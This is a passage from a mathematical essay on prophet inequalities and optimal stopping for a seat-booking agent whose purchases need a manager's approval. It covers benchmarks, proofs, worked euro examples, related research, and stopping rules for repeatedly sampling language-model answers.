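The agent can't guarantee more than half, because the model allows a manager who approves everything, and the classical limit applies in that case. The guarantee might be better if the manager is never certain to approve anything, because the classical worst case depends on a sure seat that comes before a long shot, and with such a manager no single seat is sure.

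But Martinez and colleagues show that many uncertain seats can replace the sure one. Suppose ten seats worth €100 each come up, and the manager approves each with probability 1/2. An eleventh seat then comes up that is worth €20,000 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing, and she would also approve it half the time. Counting the chance of approval, this seat is worth €100 on average. Each earlier seat, once approved, is therefore worth exactly as much as waiting, so the agent averages €100 whatever it does with them.

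The prophet takes the €20,000 when it can, which adds €100 to its average. On nearly every other evening the manager would approve at least one of the ten ordinary seats, since the chance that she refuses all ten is less than one in a thousand. The prophet therefore averages €199.40, and the agent gets just over 50% of that. With a stricter manager, the example only needs more ordinary seats. If she approves one request in ten, 66 are enough to bring the chance of at least one approval back above 99.9%.

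## Half of what?

So far we have compared the agent with a prophet who still needs the manager's approval. We could also compare it with a prophet who books any seat without asking, or with a chooser who foresees the seats but not the manager's answers. The agent earns the same number of euros in every comparison, but its share of the benchmark changes.

In the earlier example with three seats and a coin-flipping manager, the first seat is worth €600. The second is worth €1,000 or €200 with equal chances, and the third is worth €2,000 one time in five and otherwise nothing. The agent follows the best rule.

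| Chooser | Knows in advance | Needs approval? | Average | Agent's share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | the odds | yes | €500 | – |
| Value-aware chooser | all values | yes | €560 | 89% |
| Prophet | all values and approvals | yes | €650 | 77% |
| Unreviewed prophet | all values | no | €1,040 | 48% |

The value-aware chooser comes from Martinez and colleagues. Like the agent, it meets the seats in order and has to submit a seat to learn the manager's answer. On the one evening in five when the €2,000 seat is coming, it can do no better than wait for that seat, which earns €1,000 on average. On the other evenings it submits the first seat and, if the manager refuses, the second, which earns €450 on average. Its average over all evenings is €560.

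The unreviewed prophet takes €2,000 on a fifth of evenings, €1,000 on two fifths and €600 on the rest. The agent gets less than half of the prophet's average, so the guarantee of one half can't hold against this benchmark.

The €90 gap between the value-aware chooser and the prophet comes entirely from the order in which the seats arrive. If the value-aware chooser could submit the seats from best to worst, it would get the best seat the manager was willing to approve, as the prophet does.

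Hiring is a more extreme case. According to formulas from Perez-Salazar and colleagues, Smith's employer hires the best applicant on a long list 25% of the time if each applicant has a 50% chance of accepting. In half of all searches, the best applicant would refuse the job whatever policy the employer used. In the other half, the employer succeeds 50% of the time. When every applicant accepts, both rates are 37%, so the possibility of refusal lowers the overall success rate but raises the rate among searches in which the best applicant would accept.

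The benchmark matters even when nobody can refuse. Molina, Gast and colleagues (2024) study candidates whose values all have the same distribution in *Prophet Inequalities: Competing with the Top ℓ Items is Easy*. The chooser can secure about 74.5% of the value a prophet gets from the best candidate, but 96.6% of the average value of the best two.

### A prophet who needs nobody's approval

Martinez and colleagues compare the agent only with choosers who need approval. We can derive a guarantee against the unreviewed prophet by repeating the threshold proof and keeping track of the refusals.

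Suppose the manager approves each candidate with probability at least $p$, and everything is independent as before. Now let $M = E[\max_i X_i]$ be the prophet's average without review. The agent submits each candidate worth at least $t$ until the manager approves one. Let $q$ be the probability that the search ends without an approval.

The baseline is again worth $(1-q)\,t$ on average. The agent collects the excess $(X_i - t)^+$ if it is still searching when candidate $i$ arrives and the manager then approves. It is still searching with probability at least $q$, and she approves with probability at least $p$, so the average excess is at least

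$$q\,p \sum_i E[(X_i - t)^+] \;\ge\; q\,p\,(M - t).$$

The only change from the classical proof is the factor $p$. Adding the baseline gives

$$E[\text{agent's value}] \;\ge\; (1-q)\,t + q\,p\,(M-t).$$

To make $q$ drop out, we need $t = p(M-t)$, which means $t = pM/(1+p)$. The right-hand side then equals $t$ whatever $q$ is, so the agent secures at least

$$\frac{p}{1+p}\,M.$$

In the three-seat example, $p$ is 1/2 and the bound is a third of €1,040, or about €347. Half of the prophet's €650 is €325. The smaller fraction guarantees more money because it is a fraction of a larger amount.

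No rule can guarantee a larger share of the unreviewed prophet's average. Let the first candidate be worth $p$ for certain, and the second $1/\varepsilon$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise nothing. The manager approves each with probability $p$. Waiting for the second candidate earns $p \cdot \varepsilon \cdot 1/\varepsilon = p$ on average. Submitting the first earns $p \cdot p + (1-p)\,p$, which is also $p$. The agent therefore averages $p$ either way, while the unreviewed prophet averages

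$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{1}{\varepsilon} + (1-\varepsilon)\,p = 1 + p - \varepsilon p,$$

which tends to $1+p$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

Suppose the first seat is worth €100, the second has a 1% chance of being worth €20,000 and is otherwise worth nothing, and a manager approves half of all submissions. The agent averages €100, which is 33% of the unreviewed prophet's average of €299 and 67% of the ordinary prophet's €149.75.

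| Lowest approval probability $p$ | Guarantee against the prophet | Guarantee against the unreviewed prophet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

When the manager is lenient, near the bottom of the table, each percentage point of refusals lowers the agent's guarantee by only about a quarter of a point. When the manager is very strict, the guarantee is close to the approval probability $p$, so halving $p$ nearly halves the guarantee.

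The last row uses 97%, the share of permission prompts that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But $p$ is the lowest approval probability of any candidate, which can be much lower than the average. The same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, and an approval probability of 61% would correspond to a guarantee of about 0.38.

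Combining two earlier results gives a bound faster. The agent gets at least half of the prophet's average, and the prophet gets at least a share $p$ of the unreviewed prophet's average, so the agent gets at least $p/2$ of the unreviewed prophet's average. This bound is correct but lower than necessary. At $p = 0.1$ it guarantees 5% instead of 9%, because no single instance is the worst case for both results.

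The table also exaggerates what a company would gain by abolishing review, because no real agent could match the unreviewed prophet. A fairer comparison is between the agent with a manager and the same agent without one. In the three-seat example, the agent without a manager would skip the first seat. It would expect €400 from the third, so at the second it would accept €1,000 but turn down €200, and it would average €700. If the agent's valuations are right, review therefore costs the company €200 an evening, rather than the €540 gap between the reviewed agent and the unreviewed prophet.

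This loss is limited because an agent under review can still follow the rule it would use without a manager and submit the seat that rule picks. The manager approves that seat with probability at least $p$, so the agent keeps at least a share $p$ of what it would earn unreviewed. If she approves every kind of seat at least 97% of the time, the agent loses at most 3%.

### What foreknowledge of the values is worth

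The agent always gets at least half of what the value-aware chooser gets. When the manager answers at once, this follows from the earlier guarantee, because the value-aware chooser can't do better than the prophet. Martinez and colleagues prove it separately because it still holds when answers take time, whereas the guarantee against the prophet does not.

They also ask how close the value-aware chooser comes to the prophet. If the manager answers at once and approves every candidate with probability at least $p$, it gets at least

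$$\frac{1}{2-p}$$

of the prophet's average. That is about 53% for $p = 0.1$, 67% for $p = 0.5$ and 97% for $p = 0.97$.

Once the value-aware chooser knows the values, only the manager's answers are uncertain, so each candidate is worth a fixed amount with a known probability and otherwise nothing. The classical worst case requires a candidate with a large value that is almost never realized, but here every candidate's value is realized with probability at least $p$.

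To find the new worst case, Martinez and colleagues change the instance step by step, never improving the chooser's ratio. They first sort the candidates by rising value, so that the chooser has to decide on the small prizes before it learns about the large ones. They then replace the early candidates, which the best rule skips anyway, with one candidate whose certain value equals what the chooser expects from the rest. An optimisation argument finally reduces the instance to two candidates, a certain value of 1 and a value of $1/p$ that the manager approves with probability $p$. The chooser averages 1 whichever it goes for. The prophet averages

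$$p \cdot \frac{1}{p} + (1-p) \cdot 1 = 2 - p.$$

With $p = 1/2$, this could be a €100 seat that the manager is sure to approve, followed by a €200 seat that she approves half the time. The value-aware chooser gets €100 and the prophet €150.

The two bounds seem to contradict the guarantee of one half. If the agent can get as little as half of the value-aware chooser's average, and that chooser can get as little as $1/(2-p)$ of the prophet's, then the agent's share of the prophet's average could apparently fall to

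$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{2-p},$$

which is a third for $p = 1/2$. But the agent always gets at least half. So unless the manager approves everything, no instance can attain both bounds. Where the agent gets only half of the value-aware chooser's average, that chooser must do as well as the prophet. Where the value-aware chooser gets only $1/(2-p)$ of the prophet's average, the agent must get at least $1 - p/2$ of the value-aware chooser's.

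The reason is that the two bounds need different kinds of uncertainty. In the example with the €100 and €200 seats, the values are fixed, so the agent knows as much as the value-aware chooser and gets the same €100. All of the prophet's advantage comes from foreseeing the manager's answers.

Knowing the values helps most in the earlier example where ten €100 seats come before an unlikely €20,000 seat and the manager approves half of all submissions. The agent averages €100 and the prophet €199.40. The value-aware chooser knows from the start whether the €20,000 seat will turn up. If that seat won't turn up, the chooser submits the ordinary seats until the manager approves one, which almost always happens. If it will, the chooser skips all ten and submits only the last. It averages €198.90, nearly twice the agent's average.

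The prophet gains only 50 cents more on average by also foreseeing the manager's answers. The gain comes from the one evening in two hundred when the €20,000 seat turns up but she would refuse it, so the prophet takes an ordinary seat instead.

Martinez and colleagues show that even with a very strict manager, adding more ordinary seats restores the advantage of knowing the values.

### Which benchmark should the company use?

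A company that wants the manager to have a veto should compare its agent with the prophet. This benchmark includes only bookings that she would allow, and the agent's guarantee relative to it doesn't weaken as she becomes stricter.

The unreviewed prophet would also get credit for seats like the €400 one that the manager refused on the first evening because she didn't trust the connection. If she was right, the prophet would be getting credit for a mistake. This benchmark makes sense when refusals are unrelated to a seat's merits, for example when she misses some of the agent's messages.

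The value-aware chooser is useful for the narrower decision of whether the company should buy a forecast of tonight's cancellations. In the three-seat example, even a perfect forecast is worth at most €60 an evening. The company might do better to pay an airline to hold seats, since a value-aware chooser who could also choose the order would gain another €90.

Researchers also use a benchmark of this kind in other problems, where no chooser can come close to the prophet. *Online Selection with Uncertain Disruption* (Xu, Kerimov and Perez-Salazar, 2025) considers choosers such as a host who lets a flat to many guests in turn, any of whom might damage it and end the business. Suppose 1,000 guests apply, their offers are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and each guest has a 10% chance of doing such damage. An all-knowing host turns away the destructive guests and accepts the other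 900 or so. A host who can't tell them apart accepts about nine on average before one damages the flat, and so earns at most 2% as much, even if all nine pay the maximum.

Xu and colleagues therefore compare their host with one who knows every offer and can take the guests in any order, but can't foresee the damage. A fixed minimum price secures about 63% of what that host would get, and a falling minimum secures about 74.5% when there are many guests. The hosts are no better at spotting bad guests, and these percentages can't be compared directly with the flight agent's half because they measure something different.

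*When Stochastic Rewards Reduce to Deterministic Rewards in Online Bipartite Matching* (2023) uses a similar benchmark for matching arriving customers to a limited set of resources when any match may fail. Against an omniscient benchmark, the best possible guarantee approaches zero as the number of resources grows.

*A Statistical Version of Prophet Inequalities* (Assaf, Goldstein and Samuel-Cahn, 2001) found the same contrast for an employer who sees only each typist's score on a sample task and can't undo the hire. The employer can secure half of what a prophet who sees all the scores would get. But a "perfect prophet", who sees the typists' true ability, can do up to $n$ times as well as the employer with $n$ applicants. If each of twenty applicants has a 1% chance of being excellent and the scores are unrelated to ability, the employer hires an excellent typist 1% of the time and the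 perfect prophet does so 18% of the time.

The host, the matching platform and the employer all lose something when a choice fails. The flight agent doesn't, because it can submit the next seat after a refusal, so it can compete with a prophet who foresees the manager's answers.

We can also compare the agent with the best policy possible without foresight. AmaniHamedani, Aouad and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimal Stopping*, call this benchmark the philosopher. They study a chooser who doesn't know which of $K$ possible sets of odds applies. When the candidates' distributions may differ, no rule can guarantee more than $1/K$ of the prophet's average, but an algorithm can come as close as desired to the philosopher's, though getting closer takes more computing time. A low share of the prophet's average may therefore mean only that the problem is hard, but an agent that gets a low share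 of the philosopher's could be choosing better. In the three-seat example, the flight agent already follows the best rule, so it gets 100% of the philosopher's €500.

### When the manager approves the wrong seat

All these benchmarks assume that the agent's valuations are correct. Suppose the agent values a seat at €600 but overlooks that the engineer has no visa for the country where she changes planes. If the manager approves the booking without noticing, the formula records an approved value of €600. The prophet uses the same figures, so it might choose that seat too. The agent can then achieve 100% of the prophet's result even though the engineer cannot complete the trip.

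Reviewers do miss such errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' mistakes by reviewing outputs alone. In a test by Anthropic, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

The guarantee can even be higher with a worse reviewer. Suppose one seat in twenty has a hidden flaw that would cost the company €5,000. A careful manager refuses only those seats, so she approves 95% of submissions. The guarantee against the unreviewed prophet is then 0.49. A manager who approves every submission without reading it raises the guarantee to 0.50, but costs the company an average of €250 per booking.

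## When can the agent do better than half?

The agent can guarantee only half in the worst case, where a seat of certain value comes just before one with a small chance of being worth far more. It can guarantee more if skipped seats stay available, if all the seats' values come from the same distribution, if it can choose the order in which it checks them, or if it can take several seats.

Most research on these cases assumes that nobody can refuse the chooser, so we have to check whether refusals undo the gain. Foreseeing the manager's answers doesn't help an agent with a fixed minimum, as the comparison with a preview showed, or an agent whose minimum changes on a schedule set in advance. So any guarantee that a fixed or scheduled minimum achieves for ordinary values also holds for approved values, as long as the approved values meet the same assumptions.

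### Seats that stay available

If no seat expires and asking carries no penalty, the agent can match the prophet by submitting the seats from best to worst at the end of the night, as in the five-seat example. In the example with three seats and a coin-flipping manager, this raises the agent's average from €500 to €650. It works whatever the odds of approval, even if the manager's answers are related to one another, as long as her answer about a seat doesn't depend on when the agent asks.

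In practice an agent may recover only part of what it passed over. Benomar, Baudry and Perchet (2024), in *Lookback Prophet Inequalities*, let the chooser return to any earlier candidate for a share $\gamma$ of its value. The best possible guarantee is then

$$\frac{1}{2-\gamma},$$

which rises from one half when nothing is recoverable to 1 when everything is. A fixed threshold achieves it, set so that the best value falls short with probability $1/(2-\gamma)$.

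Suppose the agent can recover half of a skipped seat's value. The first seat is worth €200, and the second has a 1% chance of being worth €10,000 and is otherwise worthless. Taking the first seat earns €200. Waiting earns an average of €199, because the second seat contributes €100 on average and the agent goes back to the first for €100 on the other 99% of evenings. The prophet averages €298, so the agent gets 67% of the prophet's average, almost exactly the guarantee for $\gamma = 1/2$.

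The same formula applies if skipped seats keep their full value but each is still available only with probability $\gamma$. Refusals don't weaken the guarantee, because if the manager refuses every seat above the threshold, the agent goes back through the seats it skipped, from best to worst, and recovers on average at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the best approved value.

However, the guarantee stays at one half if the recoverable share shrinks towards zero over time. Benomar and colleagues prove this by inserting many worthless candidates between the valuable ones, so that almost none of an earlier candidate's value is left when the chooser wants to go back to it. Flight offers that lapse after half an hour therefore don't raise the guarantee, because the long shot may come two hours after the sure seat.

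A fixed fee for going back doesn't raise the guarantee above half either, because the theorem has to cover seats worth less than the fee. But if the company knows that every seat worth anything is worth at least €100, and going back costs €20, the agent keeps at least 80% of any seat's value when it goes back, and its guarantee rises to 83%.

### Seats with the same odds

The classical worst case needs two very different seats. If every seat's value comes from the same distribution, the guarantee rises to about 0.745. Hill and Kertz showed in 1982 that no rule can guarantee more, according to *Multiunit I.I.D. Prophet Inequalities via Extreme Value Asymptotics* (Kong and Murthy, 2026). In 2017, Correa, Foncea and colleagues found a rule that achieves this guarantee.

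The rule lowers its minimum as the evening goes on. To see where the number comes from, suppose that very many seats come up, spread evenly over an evening of length 1. We describe each seat by its level $x$ instead of its price, where $x$ is the average number of seats at least as good that come up per evening. Better seats are rarer, so they have lower levels. At time $s$ the agent submits every seat with a level of at most $\theta(s)$, and $S(s)$ is the probability that it is still searching.

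The prophet gets a seat of level $x$ or better with probability $1 - e^{-x}$. Peng and Tang (2026), in *Order-selection Prophet Inequality (Almost) Goes I.I.D*, design their rules so that the agent's probability is the same share $\Gamma$ of the prophet's at every level. For identical seats, that means

$$\int_0^1 S(s)\,\min(x, \theta(s))\,ds = \Gamma\,(1 - e^{-x}) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The agent's average is then exactly $\Gamma$ times the prophet's, whatever the seats are worth in euros.

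Let $s(x)$ be the time at which $\theta$ reaches $x$. Differentiating the equation twice with respect to $x$ gives $S\,s'(x) = \Gamma e^{-x}$. Since the agent finds an acceptable seat at rate $x$ at that moment, $S$ falls according to

$$\frac{dS}{dx} = -x\,S\,s'(x) = -\Gamma x e^{-x}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S = 1 - \Gamma + \Gamma(1+x)e^{-x}.$$

Dividing $\Gamma e^{-x}$ by $S$ gives $s'(x)$, and the whole schedule has to fit into an evening of length 1:

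$$\int_0^\infty \frac{\Gamma e^{-x}}{1 - \Gamma + \Gamma(1+x)e^{-x}}\,dx = 1.$$

The solution is $\Gamma \approx 0.74544$.

At the start of the evening, the agent turns down almost everything. Halfway through, it accepts seats of a quality that comes up about once an evening. Three quarters of the way through, it accepts those that come up twice, and 89% of the way through, it accepts those that come up three times.

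Benomar and colleagues note that a fixed minimum can guarantee only $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. The falling minimum does better because the agent misses fewer exceptional seats. If the fixed minimum accepts seats that come up once an evening, the agent searches for only 63% of the evening on average, so it misses 37% of the exceptional seats. With the falling minimum, it searches for 74.5% of the evening.

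The agent can still do better than half when approval is uncertain, if the manager applies the same rule to every seat. A seat's approved value is its value if she approves it and zero if she doesn't. Because the odds of approval are the same all evening, the approved values also share one distribution. When the agent measures how often a given quality comes up, it only has to count the seats that she would approve. If she approves half of all requests, whatever the seat, then halfway through the evening the agent should submit seats of a quality that comes up twice an evening. If she becomes stricter after midnight, the approved values no longer share a distribution and the theorem doesn't apply as it stands.

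Even 0.745 is pessimistic for most distributions, because the worst-case distribution changes with the number of seats. Kong and Murthy show that if the distribution stays fixed as the number of seats grows, the best rule's share of the prophet's average tends to at least 0.776 for a broad class of distributions. The share tends to 1 unless the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, enormous values account for much of the average.

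The share can be high with only a few seats. Suppose ten seats come up, each equally likely to be worth anything from €0 to €1,000. If the manager approves everything, the best rule averages €861 and the prophet €909, so the agent gets 95% of the prophet's average. If she approves half of all requests, the averages are €741 and €818, and the agent still gets 91%.

### Choosing where to look first

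If the flight agent contacts airline desks one after another, and each makes an offer that lapses when the conversation ends, the agent can choose the order. The classical worst case then disappears, because the agent can check the long shot first and take the sure seat if that fails. It has no such choice when it waits for passengers to cancel.

In the three-seat example with the coin-flipping manager, the best order is the seat that may be worth €2,000, then the one worth €1,000 or €200, then the one worth €600. The agent then averages €627.50, compared with €500 in the original order. It falls short of the prophet's €650 only because it sometimes skips the €200 seat and the manager then refuses the €600 one.

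In this setting, too, no rule can guarantee more than 0.74544 of the prophet's average, because the order makes no difference when all the seats have the same distribution. The best known guarantee was 0.7258 from 2023 until October 2026, when Peng and Tang raised it to 0.74500001, less than 0.0005 below the limit.

Their algorithm draws a random inspection time for each candidate and gives each one its own schedule of minimums. It is tuned to choose a candidate of any given value with $\Gamma$ times the probability that the candidate is the best. It is hard to find inspection times and minimums that work for every possible mixture of distributions at once. Peng and Tang themselves developed a baseline version that guarantees about 0.7389. According to their disclosure, AI systems developed the improved version, its analysis and the computer-assisted certificate that completes the proof.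 The improved version adjusts the baseline using 69 integers. Peng and Tang write that they don't yet understand conceptually why it works, and they regard it mainly as evidence that 0.74544 itself is achievable.

This guarantee also holds when the manager can refuse a candidate. The agent draws the inspection times before the search, so the minimums don't depend on the manager's answers. The agent needs to know the distribution of each candidate's approved value, so it must account for the manager's strictness when it plans the order.

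If the candidates come in a random order that the agent doesn't choose, the best known guarantee is 0.688, and no rule can guarantee more than 0.7235.

### Several places to fill

If four engineers are stranded and any seat is equally useful to each of them, a mediocre purchase uses up only one of the agent's four places. We compare the agent's total with that of a prophet who picks the four best seats the manager would approve. *Tight Guarantees for Multi-unit Prophet Inequalities and Online Stochastic Knapsack* (Jiang, Ma and Zhang, 2021) proves a guarantee of about 61% of the prophet's total for two places, 71% for four and 79% for eight.

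These numbers come from extending the earlier argument, in which the agent copies half of the prophet's choices. To copy a share $\gamma$ of them, the agent needs a free place with probability at least $\gamma$ whenever a candidate arrives. This is easier with more places, because the agent runs out early only if it makes several early purchases. The worst case is a very long list of candidates, each of which the prophet rarely takes. Jiang and colleagues show that the agent should copy on the evenings when it has the most places left.

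These shares are provably the best possible against a slightly stronger benchmark, a prophet who has to stay within the number of places only on average. Little more is possible against the ordinary prophet. With two places, for example, no rule can guarantee more than 62.7%.

The guarantee tends to 1 as the number of places $k$ grows. An older bound by Alaei, $1 - 1/\sqrt{k+3}$, gives 90% for a hundred places. The square root comes from random variation in how many seats meet the agent's minimum. If the agent sets the minimum so that $k$ seats meet it on average, the actual number typically differs from $k$ by about $\sqrt{k}$. The agent therefore either leaves about $\sqrt{k}$ places empty or fills them all and misses about $\sqrt{k}$ good seats that come up later. As a share of $k$, this loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$.

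If the best seats may come last, a fixed minimum has to be somewhat higher so that the agent rarely runs out. *Tightness without Counterexamples* (Jiang, Ma and Zhang, 2022) shows that the worst-case loss from a fixed minimum shrinks only like $\sqrt{\log k / k}$. A rule that responds to the number of places left avoids the extra loss.

When all seats have the same distribution, adjusting the minimum helps even more. With $k$ places, Kong and Murthy put the worst-case loss at about $1/\sqrt{2\pi k}$ for a fixed minimum and $\log k/(8k)$ for the best rule. For a hundred places, these formulas give shares of about 96% and 99.4%, although the second formula is exact only in the limit of many candidates and many places.

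Companies often use a shortcut that resets the minimum after each candidate so that the expected number of future acceptances equals the number of places left. Kong and Murthy find that it is nearly as good as the best rule when there are many places, but may earn only about half as much when there is one. The shortcut's minimum is too low early on. With one place, it starts the evening with a minimum that one seat per evening meets on average, while the 0.745 rule doesn't drop its minimum to that level until halfway through.

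Refusals don't change any of these guarantees, because only an approved purchase uses up a place. But the guarantees require every purchase to use the same amount of the scarce resource. If the engineers share a travel budget and one ticket could use all of it, the guarantee in Jiang and colleagues' 2021 analysis drops to about 32%, again against their stronger benchmark.

### Generating answers until it pays to stop

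When a language model answers the same prompt repeatedly, its answers all come from the same probability distribution, but they don't expire. Suppose the agent has to write a letter claiming compensation for the cancelled flight. It can keep every draft, so the only reason to stop generating more is that each one costs money.

The usual method, best-of-$N$ sampling, generates a fixed number $N$ of answers, scores them with a reward model (a program trained to predict which answers people prefer) and keeps the best. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) replace the fixed number with a stopping rule. They treat the task as an example of Pandora's box, a problem Martin Weitzman studied in the 1970s. The chooser pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and keeps the best prize found before stopping.

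When all boxes have the same distribution and cost $c$, the best rule is to stop as soon as a prize reaches the number $\tau$ that solves

$$E[(X - \tau)^+] = c.$$

If the agent already has a prize of $\tau$, opening one more box would improve on it by an average of exactly what the box costs. Suppose a draft of the claim letter is equally likely to be worth anything from €0 to €100 and costs €2. Then $\tau$ is €80. An agent that stops at the first draft worth at least €80 needs five drafts on average and ends with one worth an average of €90, for a net gain of €80. If it had to fix the number of drafts in advance, the best choice would be six, which nets about €74. It would need nine to match the average value of €90.

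Kalayci and colleagues' algorithm estimates the distribution from the scores so far instead of assuming it is known. It then makes an optimistic estimate of $\tau$ and stops once the best answer's score exceeds that estimate. They tested it on 200 prompts with four small open models and two reward models, which makes 1,600 combinations. For each combination they generated 960 answers and replayed them in 100 random orders.

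The algorithm matched the quality of best-of-$N$ with 15–35% fewer answers, and the reduction was largest when the quality target was strict. When both methods used the same number of answers on average, the algorithm found the better answer in more than 54% of comparisons for most cost settings, with ties counting as half. *BEACON* (2025) also replaces the fixed number of answers with a stopping rule, which stops early when the scores are consistent and continues when they vary.

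Kalayci and colleagues measure quality by an "acceptance rate", which they say approximates the probability that a user accepts the answer. They calculate it by comparing the answer's score with an estimate of the top 1% of scores for that prompt. No person accepted or refused answers in the experiment, so the results show how to save computation but not how a reviewer would respond.

These savings also differ from a higher prophet guarantee. The flight agent risks losing a good seat by waiting, while the letter-writing agent keeps its earlier drafts and risks only the cost of another one. If drafts were free and limited in number, it would generate them all and match the prophet, as the flight agent would if seats never expired. Kalayci and colleagues therefore compare their algorithm with the best rule for a chooser who knows the distribution and pays the same costs.

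The stopping rule also works when a manager has to approve the letter. If she approves each draft with probability 1/2 and asking her is free, the expected improvement from another draft halves, and $\tau$ falls from €80 to about €72. The agent should submit each draft worth at least €72 as soon as it is ready, and it will need about seven drafts on average instead of five.

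## What if approval depends on how good the candidate is?

So far we have assumed that the manager's chance of approving a seat doesn't depend on its value. But a manager who reads the request will probably approve a convenient flight more often than one with two tight connections. Or she may approve unusually good offers less often because she suspects a catch. Either way, the approval $A_i$ now depends on the value $X_i$.

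The agent can still secure half of what the prophet gets on average, as long as the seats are independent of one another. But the link between value and approval can make the prophet's average, and therefore the half, much larger or smaller. If the agent can only estimate how good a seat is, the manager's approval becomes evidence about the seat, and the agent has to account for that before it submits anything.

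### Why the half survives

Martinez and colleagues expect all their results to survive dependence between a candidate's value and its approval, but they don't prove it. When the manager answers at once, the proof needs only one new observation. For any threshold $t \ge 0$,

$$A_i\,(X_i - t)^+ = (A_i X_i - t)^+.$$

If the manager would approve the seat, $A_i$ is 1 and both sides equal the excess of $X_i$ over $t$. If she would refuse it, the left side is zero, and the right side is the excess of zero over $t$, which is also zero because $t$ isn't negative. The two sides are therefore equal however she reached her decision.

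Now let $M = E[\max_i A_i X_i]$ be the prophet's average, set $t = M/2$, and let $q$ be the probability that no approved value reaches $t$. The agent submits each seat worth at least $t$ until the manager approves one. As in the classical proof, the baseline is worth $(1-q)\,t$, and the agent is still searching at any given seat with probability at least $q$. Therefore

$$E[\text{agent's value}] \;\ge\; (1-q)\,t + q\sum_i E[A_i(X_i - t)^+] \;=\; (1-q)\,t + q\sum_i E[(A_iX_i - t)^+] \;\ge\; (1-q)\,t + q\,(M-t),$$

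which is $M/2$.

The proof uses independence only once, when it multiplies the probability that the agent is still searching by the average excess of the current seat. That step requires the current pair $(X_i, A_i)$ to be independent of earlier seats and earlier answers. Within the pair, approval can rise with value, fall with it or be fully determined by it.

The best rule doesn't change either. The agent should still submit any seat worth more than it expects to get by continuing to search, even if the manager refuses nine out of ten such seats.

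The value-aware chooser also keeps its guarantee of $1/(2-p)$ of the prophet's average, where $p$ is the lowest approval probability of any seat. The guarantee holds for each fixed list of values, where a link between value and approval only means that different seats have different approval probabilities. Averaging over all lists gives the same bound.

### Three managers

Suppose the first seat is worth €100, and the second is worth €1,000 one time in five and otherwise nothing. The unreviewed prophet, who needs nobody's approval, averages €280. We compare a manager who ignores quality, a discerning manager, and one who is wary of seats that look too good.

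| Manager | Approves the €100 seat | Approves the €1,000 seat | Agent | Prophet | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-blind | 50% | 50% | €100 | €145 | 69% |
| Discerning | 10% | 90% | €180 | €188 | 96% |
| Wary | 90% | 10% | €92 | €108 | 85% |

With the discerning manager, the agent should skip the first seat, because waiting for the second is worth 18% of €1,000, or €180. With the wary manager, waiting is worth only €20, so the agent submits the first seat, gets it 90% of the time, and averages €92.

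The agent earns less money under the wary manager than under the quality-blind one, but it gets a larger share of the prophet's average because the wary manager reduces the prophet's average by a larger proportion than the agent's. A company that judged its agent by this share alone would prefer the wary manager.

The approval rate can mislead the company too. If the agent never submits worthless seats, the discerning manager approves 90% of submissions, because the agent submits only €1,000 seats to that manager. The wary manager approves about 88%, nearly all of them €100 seats. The two approval logs would look much the same, although one manager's company gains almost twice as much per evening as the other's.

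The earlier guarantee against the unreviewed prophet was $p/(1+p)$. For the discerning manager that is only 9%, because she approves a tenth of €100 seats. But the proof needs an approval probability of at least $p$ only for seats that reach the threshold, which is $p/(1+p)$ of the unreviewed prophet's average. She could refuse every seat below the threshold without weakening the guarantee. With $p = 0.9$, the threshold is €133. Only the €1,000 seat reaches it, and she approves that seat 90% of the time, so the guarantee is 47%.

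No constant guarantee against the unreviewed prophet is possible without a lower limit on the probability that the manager approves a good seat. Suppose she always approves the first seat, worth €100, but approves the second, worth €10,000, only one time in a hundred. The agent averages €100 whether it submits the first seat or waits. That is just over half of the prophet's €199, but only 1% of the €10,000 that the unreviewed prophet gets. If the second seat is worth €1 million and she approves it one time in ten thousand, the agent's share of the unreviewed prophet's value falls to 0.01%.

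### Approval as evidence

A manager who turns down the seats with the highest values may know something that the agent doesn't. The agent sees the fare, timetable and airline, but may not know that the connecting airport is about to close for a strike. Let $V_i$ be the true value of seat $i$ and $S_i$ the agent's estimate of it, or more generally everything the agent can see about the seat. The manager's answer may depend on both.

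The company gets $V_i$ only if the manager approves. What matters to the agent is therefore the average true value of the seats that look like this one *and* that she approves:

$$g(s) = E[V_i \mid S_i = s,\, A_i = 1].$$

Suppose an impressive-looking seat is equally likely to be worth €1,000 or nothing. The manager approves half of the good ones but 90% of the bad ones, perhaps because the bad ones come with better sales material. Out of 100 such seats, she approves 25 good ones and 45 bad ones. An approved seat is therefore worth €357 on average, compared with €500 for all impressive-looking seats.

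Suppose a seat certainly worth €300, which she is sure to approve, comes just before an impressive one. An agent that ignores the evidence in her approval values waiting at 70% of €500, or €350, so it passes up the €300 seat. Waiting is actually worth 70% of €357, or €250.

If the manager approved every bad seat and refused every good one, the same agent's error would lead it to value waiting at €250, half of €500. It would then pass up a certain €200 seat and always end with nothing.

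With a discerning manager, the agent makes the opposite mistake. Suppose she approves 90% of the good impressive seats and 10% of the bad ones. An approved impressive seat is then worth €900 on average, and waiting for one is worth €450. An agent that ignores what her approval indicates about quality values waiting at only €250, so it settles for the €300 seat.

A discerning manager also makes it sensible for the agent to submit doubtful seats. Suppose a seat has a one-in-ten chance of being worth €1,000 and is otherwise worthless, so it is worth €100 on average. Out of 100 such seats, she would approve nine of the ten good ones and nine of the 90 bad ones, so an approved seat would be worth €500 on average. An agent that expects €400 from carrying on should therefore submit the seat, since it loses nothing if she refuses. However, the manager has to refuse 82 of every 100 such requests.

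*Matching with noise and the acceptance curse* (2006) studies a similar effect in the search for a partner, where everyone sees only a noisy signal of how desirable a potential partner is. In the equilibrium it describes, being accepted is bad news about the other person. The acceptance curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder learns that everybody else thought the item was worth less. For the flight agent, approval is bad news about a seat only if the manager approves bad seats more readily than good ones that look the same.

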